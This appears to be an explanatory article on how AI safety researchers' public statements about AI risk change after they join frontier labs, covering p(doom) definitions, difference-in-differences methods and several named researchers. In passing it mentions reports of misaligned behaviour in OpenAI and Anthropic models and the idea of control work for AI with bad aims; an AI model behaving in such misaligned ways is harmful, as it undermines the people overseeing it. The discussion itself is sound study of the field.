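# AI safety researchers' public statements before and after joining frontier labs

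## Why researchers' statements before and after hiring are compared

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Technical researchers look inside models to find out how they arrive at their answers (interpretability), test models for dangerous skills, or try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment). Others work on policy, forecasting or advocacy. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, counts about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff worldwide, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022.

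Many AI safety researchers started out in universities, nonprofits or grantmaking foundations and later took jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After the move, they are judging the risks of their employer's product rather than those of a technology that other people build. Their public statements from before and after are compared to see whether what they say about those risks, and about which research is worth doing, changes and, if so, whether the job caused the change.

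### Where researchers speak and what they say

Much of the public record is on three connected websites. LessWrong began as a forum about human reasoning and became a main venue for debate about AI. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical work and has stricter rules on who may post. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety came from it. Researchers also write personal blogs and papers, appear on podcasts and post on X. Lab staff and outsiders use the same places. One commenter under Oliver Habryka's LessWrong essay *do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026) expects the site to remain the most important AI forum for researchers, and cites as examples a piece of Anthropic's research and an outside researcher's impression that most current AI systems are misaligned.

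Where researchers make a statement affects what they say. Co-authors, and often an employer, read a paper before it is published, but nobody reads a podcast answer in advance. A post on X seldom has room for the reasoning behind a conclusion. Forums also change over time. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concedes in the discussion of his essay that the site has no formal membership and that its culture drifts with the ideas in circulation. A blog post from 2021 and an interview from 2026 can therefore differ in tone for reasons unrelated to the speaker's employer.

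Two kinds of claim matter for the comparison. A risk statement is a dated public claim about how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe is, with or without a number. On 9 September 2026, for instance, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report. That is a risk statement without a number. A method statement is a dated public claim about which kinds of safety research are promising or worth doing. A LessWrong post of 3 July 2026, one of several that link to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, has a method statement for a title: "I think alignment work is more promising than control work". (Control, in this sense, means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it turned out to have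 bad aims.)

The number people most often attach to a statement about AI risk is p(doom), an informal term for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers define it differently enough to mislead readers. For example, a researcher could consistently hold that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 10 percent and that the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control is 25 percent. She could call either figure her p(doom), so a reader who found 25 percent in an old post and 10 percent in a new one could wrongly conclude that her estimate had fallen.

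Some prominent criticism of labs belongs to neither category. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk and that his complaints concern more ordinary failures. A person can think an employer careless while holding a low p(doom), and a researcher who rates the danger very high may still think her own lab is the most careful.

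### Why outsiders care

Few legislators or journalists can check a claim about the dangers of an unreleased AI model, so they rely on people who study the subject, and they seem to listen most to those who have worked inside a lab. Hiscott and Hendrycks say that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, though they add that the heads of AI companies contributed by calling for a slowdown the same week. If joining a lab systematically makes researchers sound calmer or speak less, the public gets a skewed picture from its best-informed sources. But the public should give more weight to researchers' later statements than to their earlier ones if joining a lab gives them better evidence.

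In a comment under his essay, Habryka estimates that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. He argues that the field's general mood about how hard alignment is, and how well the world is doing at it, results largely from the incentives those companies face. The figure is one well-placed observer's estimate, and he gives no list of people or weights to support it. He mentions it in passing as the less controversial part of his worry.

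The labs' share is much smaller by headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which is 85 out of 604, or about 14 percent. For the labs to hold half the talent on those numbers, the average lab researcher would have to count for about six times as much as the average researcher elsewhere. That is hard to believe, even granting that labs pay well and choose carefully.

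The lab figures are probably too low. Several readers of the count said so, one of them putting Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. The count's author agreed that he could be underestimating labs that had grown fast and that he had left out staff who work on safety only part of the time. If the true lab total were double, the required ratio would fall from about six to about three. Another reader noticed that the author's revisions to earlier years were always upward and suggested that the whole count might be short by 50 to 100 percent. If labs and outsiders were undercounted in the same proportion, the labs' share would not change.

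A second headcount is based on a much broader definition of safety work. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs for staff numbers. When they declined, she used estimates from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searches public profiles and websites. Olson (2026) described the imbalance between safety staff and other employees in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The version published in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the figures as 373 people in safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Glass.ai included security work, efforts to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software bugs for a reward, so dividing its 373 by the 600 in the other count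 would not give a meaningful share. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but did not supply better ones.

For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report that grades AI companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but left out the numbers, while the Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+". So the share of the field inside frontier labs might still be anywhere from a seventh of all technical staff, on the narrow count, to a majority if researchers are weighted by ability, which depends on a judgement about who the able researchers are.

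Even the low end matters if the field follows a few prominent people. One reader doubted Habryka's account, arguing that well-coordinated groups are usually harder to co-opt, and pointed to empires that conquered by dividing their enemies. Habryka replied that AI safety is not well coordinated in that sense. He described a loose movement that follows whichever thinker has the most prestige at the time, which he considers easy to capture. If he is right, a change in what a dozen respected lab employees say could sway hundreds of people who never worked at a lab.

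### Five explanations of one record

Dana is an invented researcher. In 2023, while at a university, she writes on her blog that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 30 percent and that the most useful safety research is theoretical. She joins a frontier lab in January 2025. In 2026 she tells a podcast host that she puts the chance at 10 percent and that the useful work consists of experiments on current models. Although nobody disputes the dates or the words, at least five different histories could explain them.

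The job may have changed what Dana believes. Inside the lab she sees unreleased models and unpublished experiments, and she learns how her colleagues handle the problems they find. She also spends her days among people who think the problem is manageable, and she gains financially if the company succeeds. Good evidence and social pressure can both lead to a sincere change of belief, and Dana may be unable to tell which one changed her mind. An outsider has reason to adopt her figure of 10 percent only to the extent that the evidence changed it. It would help if she could describe that evidence and if it persuaded people who do not work at the lab.

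Alternatively, Dana still believes 30 percent, and the job has changed only what she says. She may expect a reporter to print her number next to her employer's name, or she may be unable to explain her real reasons without disclosing confidential results. This is an expression change, and an anonymous survey might reveal it where another podcast would not. Or perhaps Dana believed 10 percent all along and wrote 30 in 2023 because her readers and funders rewarded alarm. University departments and nonprofits have incentives of their own, so the earlier statement was not necessarily the candid one.

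Recent events show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether lab employees have become more worried or are only now saying what they already thought. Zvi describes Coxon's resignation as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people begin to voice a view they privately hold once they see others do so. If he is right, lab employees had been understating their worries for some time. But he also mentions new reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of misaligned behaviour in their models, which could have made people more worried.

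New information of that kind could also explain Dana's record, if it changed views across the field. Suppose her former officemate, who stayed at the university, also went from 30 percent to 10 percent between 2023 and 2026, because both of them read the same experimental results. Then the job did not cause Dana's change, and a study of her alone would wrongly attribute the change to it. The usual remedy is to compare her with similar researchers who did not join a lab. Habryka's argument complicates this comparison. If the officemate became calmer because respected people at labs sounded calmer, then the labs influenced him too, and subtracting his change from Dana's would remove part of the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

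Dana's change of mind may also have led her to the job. Her worry may have begun to fade in early 2024, and a lab job that once looked reckless to her may have become attractive as a result. Her two statements from 2023 and 2026 cannot reveal this, but a third from the autumn of 2024 could. Even so, a shift before the hiring date would not rule out the job's influence. If Dana already hoped to work at the lab that autumn, she might have softened her posts with the application in mind, which is called an anticipation effect.

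The last explanation is survivorship bias, which arises when only people who keep speaking are measured. If four colleagues joined the lab in the same month as Dana, all starting at 30 percent, two might drop to 10 percent, as she did, while the other two rise to 50 percent and stop posting. A reader who collects public statements would find three researchers who each fell by 20 points, although the average belief of all five fell only from 30 percent to 26. Dana's own change is real in this case, but it would be a mistake to treat her as typical of the people who joined.

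More than one of these histories can be true of the same person. Dana's estimate might have dropped five points before she applied, another five along with everyone else's, and the rest after she arrived. She might also have rounded her answer down for the podcast.

### What kind of evidence exists

No systematic before-and-after study of AI safety researchers' public statements appears to exist. The available records are partial. They consist of dated statements by named people, lists of their publications, surveys of the field, cases where someone stopped posting, and accounts by current and former lab staff of how the work affected their judgement. Researchers have studied job moves and industry ties more thoroughly in other professions, and their results can suggest what to look for. Dated statements can show that a person's public position changed, but they give little evidence of why.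 A survey that withholds names gives better evidence of private beliefs, provided it reaches the same people before and after they move.

A proper study would list every researcher who joined a lab, however much or little they speak publicly, and match each one to a similar researcher who stayed outside. The labs have not published the staff numbers or names needed for such a list. Any comparison therefore has to start with researchers who are already visible, which leaves out colleagues who stopped speaking publicly.

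## Turning dated statements into a measure of change

A before-and-after comparison of visible researchers takes five steps. An analyst lists the researchers frontier labs hired and their start dates, collects what each of them said in public before and after joining, and discards pairs in which the two statements concern different outcomes or time spans. Raters who do not know the dates place the remaining statements on a common scale. Finally, the analyst compares the change among the hires with the change among similar researchers who did not join a lab.

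### Who joined, and when

AI Watch, a website where Issa Rice and several contributors record people and organisations connected with AI safety, is an obvious source of hiring dates. Of its 9,061 positions, 1,109 have no start date and 6,172 have no end date, though many of the missing end dates presumably belong to people still in the job. The site was last updated on 16 June 2024, so everyone hired since then is missing.

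Most entries don't show whether a job involved safety. Contributors recorded no subject for 8,928 of the positions. The 363 people listed under OpenAI include Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, and Helen Toner, who sat on its board but never worked there as a researcher. The entry for the alignment researcher Jan Leike lists Google DeepMind and three other organisations but omits OpenAI, where he worked from 2021 to 2024. An analyst could use the site for a first list of names but would have to check every move against personal pages and public announcements.

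### Existing collections of estimates

Several people have collected statements about AI risk, but not to track individuals through a change of job. In 2020 a researcher posted a spreadsheet to the EA Forum that was meant to collect every numerical estimate of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, from AI or any other source. Many people in the field relied at the time on a single informal survey from 2008, and he hoped that a wide range of figures would reduce its influence. He also warned that many estimates were quick guesses, that it was often unclear what the estimator meant, and that people who estimate existential risk tend to be those who worry about it most.

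The spreadsheet is organized by estimate rather than by person, so an analyst would have to find out separately where each person worked at the time and whether they gave another figure later. It also omits researchers who never state a number, such as Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on LessWrong, Nanda told an interviewer that he would not give his p(doom) because he had little confidence in his answer and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them look more important than they are. An academic could give the same reason, so his refusal need not reflect his employer's influence.

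In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, published a form called AI Views Snapshots. Respondents give separate probabilities for about a dozen statements. These include how likely it is that AI better at science than the best human scientists will exist by 2035 and by 2100, and how likely such AI, if someone builds it, is to take power from humanity within ten years. The form also includes a statement about methods, that technical research does more than policy work to prevent AI catastrophes. People posted their completed forms on X and LessWrong, and a volunteer made a spreadsheet for comparing them.

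Respondents interpreted even this careful wording differently. One gave 99 percent for 2035 and 1 percent for 2100, which another reader took for a contradiction. The respondent had assumed that human scientists would improve so much by 2100 that no AI would still be better than them. Others asked whether a takeover by a benevolent AI counted as taking power from humanity. The LessWrong post that quotes Nanda calls the form too complex to be useful except as a fairly demanding one-time survey. Still, anyone who completed it in 2023 and has since joined a lab could complete it again, and the two sets of answers would be easier to compare than almost any two interviews.

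*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that Simon Fraser University hosts to accompany a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It sorts people by how far they trust outside control of AI, from those who think it suffices to those who think alignment is unsolvable. It also marks conflicts of interest, but only for people who lead or co-founded a company that builds frontier AI. A safety researcher who moved from a university to OpenAI would therefore be unmarked both before and after the move. The chart comes with a caution about comparing its figures directly, because definitions, time spans and conditions vary between speakers.

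### What a p(doom) figure refers to

Differences in how people define "p(doom)" can easily change an estimate by more than any plausible effect of a job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, takes the term to mean the chance that humans go extinct within about a hundred years. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ, credits the writer Isaac King with observing that some people include dystopias that humanity survives, some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broader still. Under it, a long and comfortable future confined to the Solar System could count as a catastrophe if humanity had permanently lost the chance of something far larger.

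Estimates are as hard to compare when they assume different conditions as when they describe different outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of causing extinction. Her overall estimate for extinction from superintelligence that arrives by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. She might say 40 percent to a colleague who asks how hard alignment is and 20 percent to a journalist who asks what will happen. If she spoke to the colleague before joining a lab and to the journalist afterward, an analyst could report that her estimate had halved when her views had not changed.

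The period a forecast covers can shift without anyone noticing. A forecast for "the next ten years" runs to 2033 if made in 2023 and to 2036 if made in 2026. A researcher who expected the danger to arrive only in 2035 would give close to zero the first time and her full estimate the second. A careful analyst keeps only pairs of statements in which the outcome, condition and end date match, or in which the speaker has said enough to convert one figure into the other. This rule will exclude much of the record and leave the researchers who express themselves most precisely.

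Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI did much to start the field, wants people to stop trading p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he asks for estimates conditional on what people do about the danger. He points out that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works, and that most people lack the forecasting training that would make their number meaningful. He regards his own intuitions as rough log-odds and avoids forcing them into figures because he fears this would damage his thinking. He also compares p(doom) to an astrological sign, which people use to place one another socially. He proposes asking instead for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

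Several readers defended numerical estimates. One said it was perfectly reasonable to ask about the probability of an AI takeover, and crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Another argued that numbers let a reader check whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. Readers also objected to Yudkowsky's replacement question, asking whose policy he meant and whether a policy that left a 10 percent chance of extinction would count as preventing it.

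Most of Yudkowsky's objections matter less when p(doom) is used to measure change over time. The analyst only needs each person to mean the same thing by her number on both occasions, even if two people with the same number disagree. Poor training also matters less, because a researcher who habitually overestimates will do so both times, and subtracting one figure from the other removes much of the error. The comparison with astrology is a more serious objection. If p(doom) is partly a sign of group membership, then a researcher who enters a new social circle by joining a lab has a reason to change her number even if she has learned nothing about AI.

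The post suggests separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall chance of doom. A commenter replied that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger, and that people would quote it as if it were the overall one. The distinction would still help here, because a hire who came to trust her new employer's plans might lower her overall figure without changing the conditional one.

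Nobody can check either figure against a record of past outcomes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and describes the probabilities as experts' best guesses. Comparing dated figures therefore cannot show whether someone's new position is closer to the truth than the old one.

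### Scoring statements made in words

Many risk statements contain no number. Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction is compatible with a probability of 2 percent or 90 percent. A word like "probably" covers different ranges for different speakers, which is why the LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's objections recommends giving a numerical range instead. When a speaker hasn't given a range, raters can assign one later, such as "between 5 and 40 percent", or place the statement on a short scale from negligible to near-certain. For method statements, they can record whether the speaker calls a line of research promising, doubtful or hopeless.

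The raters should not know when the speaker made a statement or where she worked at the time. Someone who expects lab staff to sound calm may read "we have a decent shot at getting through this" as reassurance from an Anthropic employee and as gallows humour from a PhD student. Other clues can remain after names, dates and employers are removed. A mention of GPT-4 probably puts a statement after its release in March 2023, and the words "our models" suggest that the speaker works at a lab. The analyst can check for such clues by asking raters to guess whether each statement came before or after the move. If they guess much better than chance, the edited statements still reveal their timing.

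At least two raters should score every statement so the analyst can see how often they disagree. If they regularly place the same sentence 20 percentage points apart, an apparent change of 15 points in one person's views could come entirely from the scoring. Researchers who stopped making public statements after they were hired have no second statement to score. For them, the analyst can only calculate how much the average would move under extreme assumptions about their current views.

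### The calculation in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor scale for small risks. A drop from 2 percent to 1 percent halves the danger and a drop from 51 to 50 hardly alters it, yet both are one point. Log-odds avoid this. If L stands for the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the estimate is

The measure of change is the difference in L between the hire's statements after and before joining, minus the same after-minus-before difference for the comparison group.

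Economists call this difference-in-differences. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. To estimate the expansion's effect on coverage, a researcher takes the change in coverage in those states and subtracts the change in states that did not expand Medicaid.

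In an invented example, a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent before joining a lab and at 15 percent two years later. Over the same two years, similar researchers outside the labs lower their estimates from 25 percent to 20 percent.

| | Before | After | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | 30% | 15% | −0.85 | −1.73 | −0.89 |
| Comparison group | 25% | 20% | −1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
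| Difference | | | | | −0.60 |

(The last column uses unrounded log-odds.) Raising e to the power of −0.60 gives about 0.55, so the hire's odds are 55 percent of what the comparison group's trend predicts. The outsiders' odds fell by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. The same proportional fall would have taken the hire's odds from 0.43 to 0.32, a probability of about 24 percent, but the hire said 15 percent, or odds of 0.18. Without a comparison group, an analyst would have attributed the hire's whole fall to the job and reported that the odds had dropped to 41 percent of their old level.

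The result is sensitive to how people round their guesses. If the hire's "15 percent" could stand for anything between 10 and 20, the ratio of 0.55 could be anything between 0.35 and 0.78. Log-odds also magnify casual remarks about tiny risks. A change from 1 percent to half a percent counts for about as much as a change from 30 percent to 18, and an answer of zero has no log-odds. The analyst should convert each person's figure to log-odds before averaging. Two outsiders at 5 and 45 percent have a mean of 25 percent, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 17 percent.

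The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose a hire's estimate falls from 6 percent to 3 while the comparison group's falls from 50 to 40. In percentage points, her estimate fell by 3 and the group's by 10, so the job appears to have raised hers by 7 points. In log-odds, hers fell by 0.72 and the group's by 0.41, so the job appears to have lowered it. The calculation in points is absurd here because it implies that her estimate would have fallen to −4 percent without the job.

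The fact that log-odds cannot produce a negative probability is not enough to make them the right scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the method is valid on every scale only under narrow conditions. In essence, one part of the population must be as good as randomly assigned to the two groups, and the outcomes of everyone else must have a stable distribution over time. Labs do not hire at random, and opinions about AI have changed considerably. An analyst should therefore explain why log-odds suit the question and also report the result in percentage points. The choice matters less when both groups start from similar levels. In the worked example, the prediction for the hire is 25 percent using percentage points and 24 percent using log-odds.

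### Whether the hire would have followed the comparison group

The −0.60 measures the effect of the job only if the hire would otherwise have changed as the outsiders did, an assumption called parallel trends. The two groups can start from different levels, as they do in the example. The assumption fails when something other than the job moves one group more than the other.

Research interests could easily cause such a failure. Suppose interpretability makes great progress for two years, and the results reassure people who run experiments on current models but not theorists. If labs hire mostly experimenters and most of the outsiders are theorists, the job will appear to have made the hires calmer, even though they would have grown calmer anyway. More elaborate statistics may not fix this. *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs* reports simulations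 in which four methods, including difference-in-differences, all gave biased estimates when a later shock affected the treated group differently from the comparison group.

The better remedy is to choose outsiders who work on similar problems, have similar seniority and speak in similar places. People who turned down a lab's offer would be ideal, but few of them say so in public. People who joined a lab a year or two later are easier to find, and their statements before joining can be compared with those of the earlier hires. Surveys of how views across the field have shifted can help check the outsiders' trend. None of this addresses Habryka's worry that lab staff influence the mood of everyone else. As Roth and colleagues explain, the standard model assumes that the treatment does not affect people who did not receive it.

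Researchers often test the assumption by looking at earlier periods. If the statements of future hires and outsiders changed in similar ways from 2019 to 2022, it is easier to believe that they would have kept doing so had nobody joined a lab. The test requires at least two comparable statements from each person before the move, which few people will have made. Roth and colleagues add that such tests often have too little data to detect a real divergence, and that continuing with the analysis only when the test finds none can itself distort the estimate.

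They also describe a more modest approach, in which the analyst assumes that any later divergence is no larger than the largest one seen before the treatment. Suppose the hires and outsiders had diverged by 0.30 in log-odds over an earlier period of the same length. The estimate of −0.60 would then become a range from −0.90 to −0.30, and the ratio of odds would lie between 0.41 and 0.74. The hire would still have become calmer than predicted from the comparison group, but the size of the effect would be much less certain.

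### Change before the first day of work

The calculation also depends on the job having no effect before it starts. Suppose the hire in the example had made a third statement, of 20 percent, one month before starting, and that the comparison group had reached 20 percent by then. Then −0.25 of the −0.60 would have come before the first day of work and −0.35 after. An analyst who used the third statement as the baseline would report only the −0.35.

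That is a mistake if the −0.25 is an anticipation effect, which is part of the job's effect, but not if it is a change of mind that led her to apply. The dates alone don't show which it was, so a sensible analyst would calculate the effect twice, with one baseline from well before the person could have been considering the job and another from just before the start, and report both results. The date of the application or of a recruiter's first approach would be more useful than the start date, but these dates are rarely public.

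Economists who study job training have faced a similar problem for decades. People tend to enter a training programme after a spell of bad luck, so their earnings dip just before they start. Part of the later recovery would have happened without training, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the programme's effect. In *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, Heckman and Smith (1999) used data from a large experiment to find out what participants would have earned without the training. They found that the usual before-and-after and difference-in-differences methods did not produce credible estimates. People entered the programme chiefly because of changes in whether they were working or looking for work, and controlling for past earnings did not capture those changes.

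AI safety researchers may also change jobs at unusual moments. A researcher who normally puts the risk at 25 percent might be badly frightened by a new model, say 40 percent that month, and join a lab to help. A year later she says 25 again. Her estimate has fallen sharply since she was hired, but only because she has returned to her usual view. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. Analysts can exaggerate this effect when they collect statements, because alarming remarks are quoted more often and are easier to find.

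### Matching on the starting number

Pairing each hire with an outsider who gave the same probability at the start can create a false effect. Suppose people who later join labs usually say 30 percent and outsiders usually say 15, with some variation from one interview to the next. The outsiders who match the hires are then mostly people whose first answer was unusually high for them, and many will answer closer to 15 percent at the next interview. If the hires stay at 30 while the matched outsiders fall from 30 to 20, the formula gives +0.54, as if the job had raised the hires' odds by 71 percent.

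The error can also go the other way. If future hires are calmer than the average outsider, matching selects outsiders whose earlier statements were calmer than usual for them. These outsiders later return to their usual level of worry, which makes it appear that joining a lab calmed the hires. Daw and Hatfield (2018) demonstrated the general problem by simulating a treatment that had no effect. When the two groups had different usual levels but the same trend, an analysis without matching was unbiased, while matching on the earlier level produced a spurious effect. The bias grew with the gap between the groups and with how much each unit's readings fluctuated.

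*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* concludes that matching on past outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Matching on past outcomes makes sense here if a person's current level of worry drives the decision to join a lab. If people join because of the kind of research they do or where their friends work, matching on those characteristics is safer. Averaging several earlier statements from each person would help in either case, since a single unrepresentative statement would count for less.

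### How much a handful of hires can show

Perhaps a dozen prominent researchers have given comparable figures before and after joining a lab, and the number for any one lab will be smaller. Adding outsiders to the comparison does not make up for having few hires. If each person's change has a random component with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ²/N₁ + σ²/N₀, where N₁ is the number of hires and N₀ the number of outsiders. More outsiders shrink only the second term, so with one hire the variance stays above σ².

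Suppose the random component has a standard deviation of 0.5, slightly less than the difference in log-odds between 20 and 30 percent. With one hire and 100 outsiders, a conventional 95 percent interval around the estimate of −0.60 runs from about −1.58 to +0.39, so the hire's odds could be anywhere from a fifth of the predicted value to almost one and a half times it. With five hires who averaged the same change, the ratio of actual to predicted odds would lie between 0.35 and 0.86, and with twenty, between 0.43 and 0.70.

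Those intervals assume that the analyst knows how noisy the hires' statements are. In practice she has to estimate the noise, and standard methods do this badly when the treated group, here the hires, is tiny. A regression fits a single hire perfectly, so the usual formula treats that person's figure as free of noise. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated data with 100 untreated units and no true effect, then applied a test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The false alarm rate was 84 percent with one treated unit, 35 percent with two and 15 percent with five. An analyst who ran an ordinary regression on one hire would therefore probably find a "significant" effect even if joining the lab had changed nothing.

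One alternative they review is to judge whether the hire's change is unusual by comparing it with the outsiders' changes. If 8 of 100 outsiders lowered their log-odds by 0.89 or more over the same two years, the hire's fall is fairly large but not extraordinary. This approach works only if the hire's statements vary about as much as the outsiders' do. They may not if her employer reviews her interviews, or if she gives ten times as many interviews as before.

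Hires at the same lab are also not independent. They read the same internal results, spend time together and may receive the same advice from the communications department. If the random parts of their changes have a correlation of 0.5, five hires at one lab provide about as much information as 1.7 unrelated ones. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, found that some methods that work with one treated unit, even when units are weakly correlated, may fail with several. They propose alternatives, which require stronger assumptions or give wider intervals. Five safety researchers hired across three labs would be more informative than five hired by Anthropic alone.

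## What named researchers said about risk before and after being hired

The comparison covers people hired by a frontier lab as safety researchers or strategists who made at least one dated statement about risk before being hired and at least one after. The statements can be in words or figures, and people who have since left the lab still qualify. This rule excludes some familiar names, such as Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Coxon had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, so an analyst would need a statement from before both jobs to compare with the post.

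The table includes four people, though two only partly fit a comparison of statements about risk before and after being hired. Joe Carlsmith made his latest statement after accepting a job at Anthropic but before starting it. Holden Karnofsky's earlier statement is about how soon powerful AI might arrive, not how dangerous it would be. "Second-hand" marks a figure that someone else reported.

| Person | Move | Statement before | Statement after | What the statements refer to | Venue |
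|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic, January 2023 | 80% (second-hand, about 2022); "on the pessimistic side" (January 2023) | Over 10% (September 2026) | Before: unspecified. After: human extinction within the next decade | Forum comment and forum post; public post |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, November 2025 | About 5% (2021); above 10% (2022) | "Double-digit" (November 2025, just before starting) | Before: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. After: destruction of humanity's entire future, no end date | Long report; farewell post |
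| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic January 2025 | At least 10% (2016) | Roughly 50/50 (July 2025) | Before: arrival of transformative AI within 20 years. After: things going well even if humanity stays reckless | Blog post; podcast |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Nonprofits to OpenAI, 2022; left April 2024 | 65% (second-hand, about 2021) | 70% (2023, at OpenAI); 70% (June 2024, after leaving) | "AI doom"; later, AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity | Forum comments; newspaper |

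No pair of statements from before and after a hire clearly matches in outcome, condition and end date. Comparing them without accounting for these definitions would suggest that Hubinger became much less worried, Carlsmith became more worried and Kokotajlo's view barely changed. All four researchers also kept speaking publicly, so their records cannot rule out survivorship bias.

### Evan Hubinger

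Hubinger spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before joining Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team. His row contains the only apparent fall, from 80 percent to 10 percent. A fall of that size would cut his estimated odds of disaster from 4 to about 0.11, a factor of 36.

The 80 percent figure for Hubinger is secondhand. It comes from a comment in a forum argument about whether anyone really builds AI while expecting it to kill them. The commenter listed several lab researchers with high estimates and wrote that Hubinger "was at 80% about a year ago", without quoting him or saying which outcome the estimate was for. The comment was probably written between March 2023 and April 2024, because it cites remarks that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in March 2023 and apparently counts Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, as a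 current lab employee. That would place Hubinger's estimate between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. He was at MIRI for most of that period, so he probably gave it before joining a lab.

Hubinger's own account of the move is firmer evidence. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), published the week before he started, he described his overall estimates of existential risk as "on the pessimistic side", which is consistent with a figure of either 80 or 40 percent. He also said that readers should not infer from his decision that his beliefs about AI safety had substantively changed. Anyone looking for an earlier baseline in his own words could start with the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a long podcast interview from July 2020.

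In September 2026 Hubinger publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, as Axios reported.

Hubinger could hold both numbers at once, because an unqualified p(doom) usually covers much more than extinction within a decade. He might still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 80 percent and think that half of that risk falls within the next decade. If he also thought that humans would die out in 40 percent of those cases and survive without control of their future in the rest, the chance of extinction by 2036 would be 16 percent. That is consistent with "over 10 percent", but so is 60 percent, because he gave only a lower bound. His estimate may therefore have fallen, risen or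 stayed the same.

It seems unlikely that Hubinger first grew less worried about risk and sought the job as a result, given what he wrote when he joined. He had some reason to reassure worried friends that he hadn't changed, but he also told them that Anthropic's work on making its models more capable "absolutely has negative externalities", which an applicant trying to please an employer would be unlikely to say. The job does not seem to have stopped him from voicing alarm either. He made his 2026 statement weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios notes that many people took the statement for a communications blunder and others for fear marketing, and a team leader may have freedom that a new hire lacks. It is unclear whether inside evidence, colleagues or public news has changed his private estimate of the risk since 2022.

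Hubinger argued that someone pessimistic about AI should be willing to make high-variance bets, meaning choices that could turn out very well or very badly, because there is less to lose if disaster is the default outcome. He counted building frontier models to study their safety and influence other labs as such a bet. By this reasoning, a high p(doom) can lead someone to join a lab, which complicates the usual suspicion about who goes to work there. The hires would then start out more worried than similar people who stayed outside, and part of any later fall in their p(doom) could be regression to the mean.

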